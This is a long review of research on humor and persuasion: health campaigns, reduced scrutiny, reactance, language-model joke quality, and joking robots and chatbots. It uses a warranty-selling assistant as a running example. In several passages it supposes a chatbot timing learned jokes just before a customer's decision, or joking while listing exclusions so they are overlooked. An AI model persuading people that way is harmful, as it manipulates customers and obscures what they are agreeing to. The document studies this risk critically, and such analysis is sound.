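Humor helped only the posters on end-of-life planning. Just 4% of the people who saw them had ever been encouraged to make such plans, compared with about a fifth for each of the other two subjects. About half said they would at least glance at a humorous planning poster in a station, compared with 39% for the plain version. In a second survey, on smoking and exercise, the humorous posters again scored worse than the plain ones. Suka and Shimazaki conclude that humor is useful for drawing attention to things people don't know or care about.

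Their data also support a more mundane explanation, that the scores depended on how easy people found the message to understand. Across the nine posters in the first survey, the two were almost perfectly correlated (r = .97). The humorous drawings made the message about end-of-life planning clearer and the one about bone marrow donation more confusing. Because each version had only one drawing, the experiment can't show whether a different joke about bone marrow would have done better.

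Confusion also came up in interviews with Malaysian women about breast cancer screening. *A qualitative study exploring Malaysian women's preferences for authority or emotional appeals* describes a message about a doctor who understands "breast language". Some of the women took it literally and objected that breasts can't speak. Others felt that the humorous messages made light of a serious matter. Interviews like these can't measure how often jokes fail, but they show that a joke needs extra interpretation, which some people will get wrong.

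Two recent reviews support using humor in health messages, with reservations. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), which covers 62 experiments, recommends humor for people who lack the motivation or ability to think about a health message, and for easing distress about an illness or treatment. It advises caution with severe conditions, vulnerable groups, young people and parents. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviews 32 studies of health messages from professionals and institutions. Of the 19 studies of audience engagement, 18 found that humorous messages got more views, likes, comments or shares. The other found that humorous YouTube videos about depression and anxiety got fewer likes.

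The studies Hu and colleagues reviewed rarely observed a direct effect of humor on health behavior. Someone can share a funny video about sunscreen and still not wear any. Forced humor can also put people off. In one study they describe, Australian teenage girls called humorous messages in a proposed exercise program "uncool".

Jokes at the audience's expense can also backfire. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes research by Nicholas Carcioppolo and colleagues that compared mocking, friendly and serious ads. One mocking ad for flu vaccination read, "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy," a dig at people who believe vaccines contain them. The ads were funniest to people who already agreed with the message and least funny to those whose opposition came from their values, who could take the mockery as a personal attack. Mockery may therefore harden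 the views of the people the campaign most needs to reach. Carcioppolo sees more hope of persuading people whose views on the subject don't rest on deeper values.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments more readily than failed ones, could make humor look more effective than it is. Suppose the true effect is a d of 0.26, as in the meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues. An experiment with 50 people in each group would reach statistical significance only if its measured d were about 0.40 or more. If journals published only significant results, every published experiment of this size would exaggerate the effect by at least half. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect. Eisend found signs of bias in academic research on humor in advertising.

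Badly chosen jokes could make a message less persuasive, and not every experimenter checks that the jokes are funny. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 34 experiments outside advertising and found that 62% had checked whether people found the humorous material funnier than the alternative. Only five measured positive emotion afterwards. The experiments most often used existing content from traditional media, such as television clips. Two clips differ in many ways besides humor, including the presenter, the pace and the information, and any of these could have changed people's minds.

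Most of the outcomes are also self-reported. Someone who has just enjoyed a funny ad may rate themselves as more likely to buy the product because they are in a good mood, then never buy it. The tipping experiments avoid this problem, but a tip follows the joke within minutes and costs little, so they are a poor guide to whether a joke would help sell a three-year warranty.

These averages may not apply to AI. Eisend's data end in 2004 and Walter and colleagues published in 2018, so neither analysis includes a conversation with a current language model. Ads, posters and television clips also can't respond to their audience, while a chatbot can. It could drop the jokes when a customer sounds worried, which might avoid some of the trivialization found in health campaigns. It could also learn which jokes a customer enjoys and use them just before asking for a decision, or repeat the same sort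 of joke every day until the customer was sick of it. An average from one-way messages can't predict which of these would happen or how large the effect would be.

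## Does humor make people examine a message less closely?

Amused people sometimes raise fewer objections, but researchers have seldom checked whether amusement also makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The second question matters more to anyone taking advice, because a customer who stops objecting to a warranty loses something only if the objections were sound. The experiments used advertisements, comedy and public health messages written by people, so any conclusion about chatbots drawn from them is an inference.

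### Why a joke might disarm a listener

Getting a joke takes effort, which may leave people with less attention for everything else. Dannagal Young, a communication researcher, proposed this explanation for late-night political comedy in 2008 and reported that people scrutinized an argument less when it was made in a joke. LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues (2014) explain in *Humor Works in Funny Ways* that viewers have to work out what a satirist means from what the satirist says, which leaves less attention for finding flaws in the argument. If that is right, an equally demanding distraction should have the same effect even if it is dull, and people should remember less of the serious information around a joke.

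A good mood could also make people examine a message less closely, without using up their attention. Someone enjoying a conversation may not want to spoil it by objecting. In that case, a pleasant remark with no joke in it should work about as well as humor, and a distracting arithmetic problem should have no effect.

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne suggested in 2007 that people may understand a funny message and then set it aside as "only a joke". This message discounting lowers scrutiny, because there is little point in checking a claim that doesn't seem serious, but it should also make the message less persuasive. LaMarre and colleagues point out that listeners choose to discount a message but don't choose to be distracted, so distraction gives the speaker more control.

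A joke might also make pressure less unpleasant. People who feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose often respond with anger and negative thoughts, which psychologists call reactance. If a joke makes the pressure seem less serious, it should help a pushy message much more than a polite one.

All of these explanations predict fewer objections, so counting objections can't tell them apart.

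### Jokes, sums and suspicious students

*Those who laugh are defenseless* (2012), by Madelijn Strick and colleagues, reports three experiments with university students that separated the effects of distraction from those of good mood. *Humour reduces our resistance to aggressive marketing* (Jarrett, 2012) describes one in which 86 Dutch students saw pictures of 12 foreign peppermint brands. Each brand appeared with a funny text, a pleasant but unfunny text, a neutral text or a simple math problem. Beforehand, the experimenters made half the students suspicious by claiming to work with a cunning supermarket manager who planned to bombard students with ads and was willing to use subliminal messages.

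Three minutes later, the students sorted words as positive or negative, with a brand flashing up just before each word. A brand with good connotations should make people quicker to recognize a positive word. The suspicious students had formed negative associations with the brands, except where a joke or a math problem had distracted them. Pleasant texts, funny or not, gave the brands positive associations. Jokes therefore both prevented negative associations, by distracting the students, and created positive ones, by being pleasant.

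Another of the experiments showed students energy drink brands with pictures and asked how many discount coupons they wanted for each brand. Students generally preferred the brands they had seen with pleasant pictures. Suspicious students also preferred brands shown with funny or distracting pictures. Asking for coupons is closer to real buying than a word-sorting task is, though it costs nothing.

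These are good experiments on distraction, but they gave the students no arguments to examine. The suspicious students disliked the peppermint brands because of what they had heard about a supermarket manager, and the jokes prevented that dislike. This is different from missing a false claim about what a warranty covers, which the experiments didn't test.

The evidence on memory also supports the idea that humor distracts people. In *The puzzle of joking*, Strick, Holland and colleagues (2010) note that earlier studies in cognitive psychology, marketing and education had found that humor draws attention away from serious information presented at the same time. In *Exploring memory for product names advertised with humour*, Hansen, Strick and colleagues found that humor made people remember the ads better but the products worse.

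This suggests that the position of a joke matters. If an assistant jokes while listing what the warranty excludes, the customer might remember the joke and forget the exclusions. But a joke about one of the exclusions could make that exclusion easier to remember. Distraction may also matter less in a written chat than on television, because the customer can scroll up and reread the list, though with a voice assistant they would have to ask to hear it again.

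### Fewer objections, but the same opinions

*Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication* (Betsch, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered studies that measured counterarguing. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned tests in advance, and they worked with Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and comedian.

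In the first study, 3,964 people filled in questionnaires at two of his live shows. One show included ten minutes of comedy about organ donation, and the other didn't mention it. People who found the routine funnier reported less reactance (r = −.19) and questioned only slightly less of what he said (r = −.08). People who already approved of organ donation may also have enjoyed the routine more, and neither audience heard the same information delivered seriously.

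The second study fixed this problem. Betsch and colleagues randomly assigned 144 students to hear a funny podcast or a neutral one with the same information, both presented by von Hirschhausen. The students rated the funny version 5.24 out of 7 for funniness and the neutral one 2.29. Their attitudes, intentions and knowledge improved about equally after both versions, but fears about organ donation fell slightly more after the funny one. In each group, 20% took home a leaflet with a donor card.

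Students who found their podcast funnier did argue with it less. Each extra point of funniness went with 0.24 points less counterarguing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to −0.01. Each point less of counterarguing, in turn, went with attitudes that were 0.15 points more favorable. The funny podcast scored 2.94 points higher for funniness, so its estimated effect on attitudes by this route is:

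2.94 × (−0.24) × (−0.15) ≈ 0.1 points on a seven-point scale

The interval for this indirect effect ran from just below zero to 0.23, so the effect was not statistically significant, and any real effect was small.

The result for counterarguing is also fragile. Betsch and colleagues measured it with a single statement, "I questioned some statements," because responses to the two statements they had planned to combine weren't consistent enough. When they repeated the analysis for intentions, with fewer people, the estimate was again −0.24, but its interval included zero. The experimenters chose which podcast each student heard but couldn't control how funny the student found it, so students who were inclined to object may have enjoyed the jokes less for that reason. The funny version also lasted seven and a half minutes, compared with four for the neutral one.

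In this study, students who heard the funny version learned as much as the others, so any objections it removed did not leave them with less accurate beliefs. Dropping an objection can even make someone better informed. For example, the knowledge test included the false statement that a brain-dead person can wake up again, and anyone who believes this has an obvious objection to organ donation. However, the podcast's information was meant to correct such mistakes, so the study can't show how many errors the students would have accepted if the comedian had been wrong.

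### Would amused people still notice a bad argument?

To test this, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the arguments as well as the humor. If a joke makes people examine a message less closely, strong arguments should be less persuasive relative to weak ones than they usually are.

Suppose some customers hear that the three-year plan costs less than one typical repair, which is a strong argument, while others hear that the plan comes in an attractive folder. They then rate the plan from 1 to 7. These invented ratings show two ways in which a joke could raise the average from 4.0 to 4.4:

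| Pitch | Strong argument | Weak argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joke | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Joke makes the plan more appealing | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Joke reduces scrutiny | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

In the middle row, the joke makes everyone a little keener to buy, but customers still see that the folder is a poor reason to do so. In the bottom row, they have partly stopped noticing the difference. Testing only one argument, or looking only at the average, would not distinguish these results. The narrower gap in the bottom row is better evidence of reduced scrutiny than a short list of objections, because people who have weighed the arguments and agree with them also list few objections.

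In 1999, Thomas Cline and James Kellaris tested humor in print ads and found that it helped ads with weak arguments more than ads with strong ones. This is roughly what we would expect if humor reduced scrutiny, and it is more worrying than anything in the organ donation studies. Other explanations are possible, though. Ads with strong arguments may have little room to improve, and readers may find a joke out of place beside a serious case that needed no help. The result also comes from print ads, which readers can skim and which can't answer questions.

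Experiments of this kind need about four times as many people as a simple comparison. Detecting humor's average effect on persuasion takes about 460 people, while detecting a narrowing of the gap by the same amount would take roughly 1,850. This is because the narrowing is a difference between two differences, so the random error in all four groups adds up. Small experiments can therefore easily miss a real loss of scrutiny.

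Some humor may make people think harder. *How humor can promote central-route persuasion* (2021) reviews studies in which purely cheerful humor persuaded people only on topics they cared little about. It argues that humor that evokes mixed feelings, such as joy and sadness together, prompts more careful thought because people work to make sense of their conflicting reactions. The evidence for this is preliminary, and most chatbot jokes are probably closer to the cheerful kind.

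### "Only a joke"

LaMarre and colleagues compared discounting and distraction directly. They randomly assigned students to one of three cartoons and analyzed the answers of the 94 who could see and hear them properly. One was a cheerful satire in favor of US healthcare reform, with characters such as Co-pay Cobra and Denial Crocodile. Another made a similar case with grim stick figures and attacks on insurance companies. The third was a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon with no political content. The students then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5:

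| Cartoon | It was just a joke | Hard to think about the arguments | Looked for flaws in the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful satire | 3.97 | 3.54 | 3.37 |
| Grim satire | 3.52 | 4.07 | 2.67 |
| *Tom and Jerry* | 1.72 | 2.82 | 3.62 |

As LaMarre and colleagues had predicted, students discounted the cheerful satire more than the grim one, and they found it harder to think about the arguments in the grim one. Students who looked harder for flaws agreed less with healthcare reform.

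But the bottom row casts doubt on the measurements. By these ratings, the students were least likely to dismiss *Tom and Jerry* as a joke and most likely to have searched its political arguments for flaws, although the cartoon had no political arguments. Some of them presumably didn't know how to answer such questions about a cartoon. The students also weren't shown a serious version of the case for reform, which would be needed to tell whether humor reduces scrutiny. They found the grim satire least funny and searched it least for flaws, but it also made them much angrier about healthcare. Their anger could explain the lack of scrutiny at least as well as the effort of understanding the jokes.

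Discounting might also wear off. Someone could remember a comedian's claim about taxes after forgetting that it came from a comedy routine, and start to believe it. Psychologists call this delayed gain in persuasion a sleeper effect, and Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne reported signs of one for funny messages about social issues.

Later evidence hasn't supported a sleeper effect for humor. Walter and colleagues found no delayed effect in their 2018 meta-analysis. In the organ donation experiment, attitudes were still more favorable after four weeks than at the start, but the funny podcast had gained no advantage over the neutral one. A sleeper effect also requires people to remember the message better than the circumstances in which they heard it. Hansen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with humorous ads, where people remembered the ad but forgot the product. The effect may still occur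 when the claim is the punch line, because then people can't remember the joke without it.

Discounting usually makes a message less persuasive, but it can help a speaker who has something to hide. This may be why listeners in Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments tended to doubt unflattering facts that speakers revealed with humor. *The Interpersonal Consequences Of Humor* (Bitterly, 2018) mentions that good moods draw people's attention away from negative information, which could also contribute if some listeners barely notice the unflattering fact.

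An assistant could joke that a warranty covers everything except the parts that break. If the warranty excludes the pump and the motor, the joke is a fair warning, and the company could later point out that it had told the customer. But a customer who takes it as a harmless dig at warranties in general learns nothing about this one. The speakers in Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments were people revealing things about themselves, so we can only guess that customers would treat a chatbot's joke about a product the same way.

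### When the joke itself causes resistance

In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025) tested whether a joke softens pressure. In April 2021, they recruited 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Each saw a made-up Twitter post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Half the posts were polite ("Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine") and half were forceful ("You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine"). Half of each kind contained a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a kid needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. The others had a plain sentence about how well the vaccines worked.

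The forceful posts raised people's sense of a threat to their freedom from 3.09 to 3.97 out of 7, about equally with and without the joke. The forceful wording may also have made the joke less funny. The joke added 2.48 points of funniness to the polite post but only 1.60 to the forceful one, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The joke was related to reactance in two opposite ways. It raised funniness ratings by 2.48 points, and each additional point was associated with 0.07 units less reactance (a unit is roughly one standard deviation), which implies a decrease of about 0.17 units. But among people who gave the same funniness rating, those who had read the joke felt 0.33 units more reactance than those who hadn't. Together, these results imply a net increase of about 0.16 units.

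Richards and colleagues suspect that the joke made the CDC seem flippant and disrespectful to people with doubts about the vaccine, even to those who found it funny. They did not measure what people thought of the CDC, so this is a guess. *Being funny is not enough* (2019) similarly reports, from four samples of ads, that ads meant to be funny sometimes caused negative feelings regardless of how funny people found them. Those feelings mattered more for attitudes to the brand than the funniness did.

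There are reasons not to make too much of the 0.33, which applies only to the polite post. For the forceful post, the same regression gives an increase of only 0.05 (0.33 − 0.28), which would mean the joke annoyed people mainly when the rest of the message didn't. The difference between the two posts could easily be due to chance, and Richards and colleagues say their sample was too small to detect small interactions.

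The comparison at equal funniness is also odd, because someone who rates a joke 2 out of 7 has read a joke that failed, while someone who gives a plain health notice the same rating has read an ordinary health notice. Some of the extra reactance may therefore be irritation at a bad joke. People who were already angry about vaccines may also have refused to find the joke funny, which would exaggerate the benefit of finding it funny.

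The experiment also doesn't show that the joke made people think worse of vaccines overall. Through reactance, the joke lowered attitudes by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale by one route and raised them by 0.09 by the other. Apart from reactance, it raised attitudes by an estimated 0.52 points. That estimate wasn't statistically significant either, but it is much larger than the 0.16-point decrease. The joke probably irritated some people, and its effect on their opinions is uncertain.

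Which route matters more may depend on the audience's existing beliefs. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) describes a study of parents and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A clip from *The Daily Show* helped get around the reactance of parents who held false beliefs about the vaccine's safety. For parents whose beliefs were already accurate, a message without humor strengthened those beliefs more.

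The ball pit joke also made fun of the worry it was supposed to relieve. The laundry joke makes fun of the assistant, so it might offend a nervous customer less. Richards and colleagues tested only one joke, so they can't say whether that difference matters.

### Jokes that help people resist

The same properties can help humor protect people from persuasion. Inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in the 1960s, holds that people resist an argument better if they have already met a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. A typical inoculation warns people that someone will try to change their minds, then presents and refutes some of the arguments.

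Compton and van der Linden describe many inoculations that use jokes as the weakened dose. In one, researchers prepared people for a petition in which scientists supposedly called global warming a hoax. They pointed out that the signatories included Charles Darwin and Dr Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls. The online game *Bad News* uses satire and sarcasm to teach players the tricks used to spread misinformation. In another study, people who watched a political parody were less persuaded by a political ad shown afterward.

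Meta-analyses have found that games like *Bad News* work, but nobody has yet measured the jokes' effect separately. Compton and van der Linden, who favor using more humor, acknowledge this and suggest comparing two versions of a game that are identical except for the humor. The jokes may help people learn, attract players who would not otherwise play, or do nothing.

Warnings can also help people resist humor. In a study of messages about compulsory college exit exams, sarcastic arguments were more persuasive than literal ones, but explaining beforehand how sarcasm influences people removed the advantage. A similar warning about parody videos from corporate front groups made viewers more resistant to the videos' arguments and more likely to recognize the attempt to manipulate them. If people discount or overlook the argument in a joke partly because they don't expect it to influence them,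 a warning could lead them to examine it somewhat more closely.

However, warnings don't always work. In Compton's early research, a written warning failed to protect people's support for a politician against late-night television jokes, and sometimes reduced it further. Compton suggested that a warning about something so trivial surprised people and made them reconsider the politician. Warning people about late-night humor in general didn't help either.

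The sarcasm study found a different drawback. When people were warned to expect sarcasm but received a literal argument, they resisted it less than they would have without the warning. A notice that a chatbot may use jokes to sell things could have the same effect if customers watched for the jokes and became less critical when it turned serious.

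## Do people warm to an AI that jokes?

People usually like a machine more when it jokes, at least when they first meet it. It is less clear whether they feel rapport with it, because most experiments measured how funny, pleasant or likable the machine seemed in a single session. Most of these machines also followed a script, so there is little evidence about conversations with current language models.

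### The same jokes from a person and from a computer

In 1999, Morkes, Kernal and Nass ran two experiments to find out whether jokes work as well for a computer as for a person. In the first, participants did a task over a network with a partner they believed was a person in another room. The partner's comments were preprogrammed, and some participants got a version with jokes. Those participants found their partner more likable, felt more similar to the partner and reported more cooperation. They also joked more and answered more sociably. The jokes didn't change how long the task took or how much effort participants put into it, although interface designers at the time generally assumed that humor would distract users and waste their time.

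In the second experiment, the researchers told people that their partner was a computer. The jokes had broadly the same benefits, but people were less sociable and less amused than those with a supposedly human partner. They also felt less similar to their partner and spent less time on the task.

People may like computers less whether or not the computers joke, so the jokes could have added just as much liking for the computer as for a person. The best sign that the jokes worked less well coming from a machine is that people were less amused by them. Unlike a language model, the computer couldn't play along when someone joked back, because all its comments were written in advance.

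### How funny are language models?

Early chatbots told few different jokes. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) cite a 2023 test in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

ChatGPT did better when it had to write something new. In October 2023, Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 Americans the same tasks, such as inventing a funny meaning for the acronym "C.O.W." (*How funny is ChatGPT?*, 2024). Another 200 people rated the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the humans' 2.20. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3, so ChatGPT outscored amateurs whose own answers weren't rated very funny. In a second study, though, students found its satirical headlines about as funny as real ones from *The Onion*.

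Newer tests suggest that models' jokes are good on average but not as good as the best human ones. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025) compared memes made by people, by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by the two together. According to Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows*, GPT-4o's memes were funnier on average, but people made the top-rated ones.

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, tested three models on Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. They used 200 prompts from Oogiri websites and took the human answers with the most, average and fewest votes. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4. The researchers call one of their scales "empathy", but it measures how relatable an answer is:

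| Answer | Funniness | Relatability |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to be serious | 0.98 | 2.02 |

Gemini came close to an average player. Of the five qualities the researchers rated besides funniness, it trailed the best human answers most in relatability. GPT-4.1's serious answers were also more relatable than its attempts at humor. This could matter for rapport, because a clever joke that doesn't relate to people's own lives may amuse them without making them feel understood.

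In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, held its first contest for writing jokes. The rules made it hard to reuse old material because each joke had to include two words that rarely occur together or relate to a given news headline (SemEval, *MWAHAHA*, 2025). Members of the public then chose the funnier of two entries. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (*SemEval-2026 Task 1*, 2026) report that 37 teams took part and that Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts tied for first place in every part of the contest. Some more elaborate systems scored higher, but for most of them the margin was too small to be sure they were better.

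Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which ranked first in English and Chinese in a joke-writing contest, generated 50 jokes for each prompt and then tried to predict which one people would like. They argue that choosing a joke is now harder than writing one because audiences differ so much. On one set of jokes, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, their method predicted people's choices correctly 77% of the time after learning from the same audience, but only 51% to 66% of the time after learning from a different one. A chatbot that talks to the same person for months has far more chance to learn what that person finds funny, though the contest didn't test this.

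People often disagree about which of two jokes is better. Three people who compared 60 pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026), a project to make a language model funnier, agreed on only 32% of the pairs. An AI judge matched the human consensus on 58% of pairs. This is a reason to be cautious about *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard of nine models that relies mainly on other models as judges. Two of these judges produced very similar rankings, but that may be because they share the same tastes. Sakabe and colleagues found that models gave most weight to novelty when they rated jokes, while people cared more about relatability.

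All of these tests measured how people felt about the jokes, not about the model that wrote them. The models are also at least a year old, so current ones may well be funnier.

### What the label "AI" does to a joke

People expect AI to be bad at jokes, but telling them that a good joke came from AI doesn't seem to spoil it. In the first of two experiments in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, Bower and Steyvers (2021) asked 43 people to rate jokes from 0 to 5 and guess whether a person or an AI had written them. Among the jokes written by people, those that participants felt sure were human averaged 3.16, while those they felt sure were AI averaged 1.28. The participants probably assumed that a bad joke must have come from a machine. That was reasonable in 2021, since the AI jokes in the experiment came from GPT-2, an early language model, and were mostly terrible.

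In the second experiment, 83 people saw the same jokes labeled "human" or "AI". Jokes written by humans averaged 2.83 when labeled "human" and 2.77 when labeled "AI", a tiny difference (d of about 0.05). So the low ratings in the first experiment don't show that people mark jokes down because they believe an AI wrote them.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, tested something slightly different, which was whether an AI should joke about being an AI. Each of 32 people watched two online stand-up shows by a chatbot, both openly presented as AI. In one, the chatbot had only a generic prompt to host a talk show with jokes, and it told familiar ones about things like grocery shopping. In the other, its instructions were to joke about its life as a machine. For example, it described its dreams as "404 not found". The averages were:

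| Rating | Generic show | Show about being a machine | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 3.72 | 4.89 | Yes |
| Warmth | 3.41 | 4.36 | Yes |
| Likeability | 5.21 | 5.76 | No |
| Competence | 3.97 | 4.34 | No |
| Emotional stability | 4.32 | 3.86 | Yes, but only just |

The laundry joke is of the second kind, because the assistant admits that it has never washed anything. These results suggest that customers would enjoy it more than a joke in which the assistant pretends to have a washing machine. But the instructions for the machine show, unlike those for the generic show, also covered timing, structure and comic technique, and viewers praised its pauses and laughter. A generic show with better delivery might have narrowed the gap.

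The likeability result is inconclusive. The machine show scored about half a point higher, and an experiment with 32 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Reactions also depended on the subject of the jokes. Viewers accepted the chatbot's jokes about its own limitations, but became uncomfortable when it kept complaining about how people treat it. Some also disliked a joke about a person crying to the chatbot at night because a boyfriend won't text back.

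### Can brain recordings show trust?

Rao and colleagues found that people rated puns about equally funny whether they thought the puns came from an AI or a human. The 57 participants had up to ten seconds to guess each punch line before they read it and rated it from 1 to 5. Puns scored 1.94 points higher than unfunny control lines when people thought they came from an AI and 1.63 points higher when people thought they came from a human, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

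The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes on the scalp. The voltage usually dips about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its context, and researchers often interpret a deeper dip as a sign that the brain is working harder to make sense of the word. Puns deepened this dip by 1.31 microvolts when they seemed to come from a human, but by only 0.26 when they seemed to come from an AI. Between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the punch line, puns attributed to the AI had the larger effect, raising the voltage by 2.68 microvolts, compared with 0.27 for those attributed to the human.

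Rao and colleagues suggest that people expected little from the AI, so they put less effort into understanding its jokes at first and then reacted more strongly when the jokes worked. This is plausible, but the recordings can't confirm it. The late rise in voltage was larger for puns that people found funnier, which suggests that it partly reflects amusement. But it also varies with surprise, novelty and attention, so the same recording could come from someone warming to the chatbot or from someone surprised that a chatbot can make a pun.

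We can learn even less about trust from the recordings. Before reading any puns, the people who were told they had an AI partner filled in a questionnaire about how honest, trustworthy and reliable they consider chatbots in general. Those who trusted chatbots more had a slightly larger late response to the puns (2.81 microvolts, compared with 2.53). This suggests that people's existing trust may affect how they respond to an AI's jokes. We can't tell whether the jokes made anyone more trusting, because the researchers didn't measure trust again afterwards. The chatbot also gave no advice, so people had no occasion to rely on it.

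### Robots that gloat, tease and apologize

A robot's style of humor seems to matter, but the best-known comparison is easy to misread. In *Robot Humor*, by Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues, 22 people watched a scene between two robots. NAO, a small humanoid, called the cat-faced iCat a "rusty bucket", then walked off and fell. In different versions, NAO laughed at itself, iCat laughed at NAO, both laughed, or neither did.

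The paper's abstract reports that people liked the robot with the more positive humor significantly more than the gloating one. The ratings in the paper are the other way around. People preferred iCat, the gloating robot, in every version:

| Who laughed | iCat (1 to 5) | NAO (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.07 | 2.00 |
| iCat, at NAO | 3.90 | 2.11 |
| NAO, at itself | 3.89 | 2.26 |
| Both | 3.64 | 2.35 |

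The preference was strongest when neither robot laughed, so humor can't explain it. People most likely disliked NAO because it was a bully. NAO was rated slightly higher in the version where it laughed at itself, and iCat slightly lower in the version where it gloated, but neither difference was significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a self-mocking robot to a gloating one.

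*Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy during Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants* (Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues, 2023) compared all four of Martin's humor styles. The 30 participants, mostly computer science students, asked an Amazon Alexa to play music and podcasts. A researcher secretly controlled the device and made it mishear some requests, then either apologize plainly or make a joke. People found the aggressive jokes funniest, but overall they preferred the assistant that didn't joke, perhaps because people who have just had to repeat a request want the music more than a joke.

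The setting matters for other robots too. Bower and Steyvers describe a study in which people found a robot's jokes less appropriate than a human's when the speaker was mediating a conflict. In another, people found jokes funnier from human actors than from robots, but only when the jokes didn't disparage anyone. Disparaging jokes disgusted people less when a robot told them, perhaps because people didn't think the robot meant it.

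### Is it rapport, or just a good joke?

Part of people's apparent warmth towards joking machines is enjoyment of the task. In *Making Social Robots More Attractive*, Niculescu, van Dijk and colleagues (2013) had visitors in Singapore deal with a robot receptionist that told two harmless, scripted jokes in some conversations. The jokes made the task more enjoyable and improved visitors' opinions of the robot's personality and speaking style. However, the pitch of the robot's voice seemed to strongly influence how visitors rated the interaction as a whole, so a pleasant voice may matter as much as humor.

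How funny people find an AI can also differ from how much they like it. Participants in Clausen and colleagues' study didn't prefer the assistant they found funniest, and the machine show in Huang and colleagues' study had a clearer advantage in humor than in likeability. How often an assistant makes people laugh would therefore be a poor measure of how they feel about it.

The better evidence for rapport comes from people's own behavior. In Morkes, Kernal and Nass's experiments, people who received jokes became more sociable and felt that they and their partner were cooperating more. These effects resemble the mutual attention and coordination in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account of rapport, although a scripted partner can't really coordinate with anyone.

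Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and others that did look at rapport. A joking virtual character made the interaction more enjoyable and improved rapport, but people rated it as less cooperative than a neutral one, possibly because it didn't seem to take the task seriously. This conflicts with the 1999 result on cooperation. Joking could therefore help an assistant's relationship with a customer while making it seem like a worse colleague, and people might enjoy its company without following its suggestions.

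None of these experiments clearly separates the effect of joking from that of ordinary friendliness. In Strick and colleagues' peppermint experiment, pleasant texts worked even without jokes. An experiment on rapport would need a similar comparison between an assistant that jokes, one that is equally warm but not funny, and one that is plain. If the first two scored equally on a rapport scale, joking would have built no more rapport than warmth alone.

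### After the first conversation

Novelty is harder to rule out, because all the experiments described here ended after one session. Several viewers in Huang and colleagues' study said they enjoyed the machine jokes because they had seldom heard a machine talk about itself, a novelty that would wear off with repeated exposure.

The limited evidence on how people respond to AI humor over time is conflicting. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people appreciated AI humor more with repeated exposure, and in their own experiment the late brain response to AI puns grew during the session. But some of Huang and colleagues' viewers grew tired of the chatbot's complaints within a show of about ten minutes. If Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's theory applies to machines, jokes would matter less after the first few conversations, and the assistant would then do better by remembering what the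 person had told it.

Repetition could spoil the effect even sooner. If a chatbot drew all its jokes at random from a list of 25, roughly as ChatGPT did in 2023, someone who asked for one joke a day would have a 60% chance of hearing a repeat within a week. Newer models can write new jokes, but the tenth joke about being a computer may still feel repetitive. Nobody in these studies talked to a joking AI for weeks, as users of companion apps do, so we don't know whether they would grow fonder of it or want it to stop joking.

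## Do people do what a joking machine suggests?

People sometimes do what a joking machine suggests, but few experiments have measured this, and their results conflict. In one, people walked more when a chatbot encouraged them with jokes. In another, jokes had no effect on how often people cooperated with a virtual partner. Most of the machines followed scripts, and most of the samples were small.

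### Advice from a funny agent

In *Does it matter if a computer jokes?*, Khooshabeh, McCall and colleagues (2011) tested whether jokes give a computer more influence. According to *Let's Be Serious and Have a Laugh* (Kulms, Kopp and Krämer, 2014), participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon, discussed them in a text chat with a virtual agent called Bradley, and then ranked them again. One version of Bradley added jokes to its reasoning, for example saying that an FM receiver could contact another ship or play some fun music. The control version left the jokes out. The researchers measured influence by how far people's rankings moved toward the ideal one during the chat.

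People who found the joking agent, Bradley, unfunny were less persuaded and departed from its suggestions. Among those who got the jokes, the funnier they found Bradley, the more they changed their rankings.

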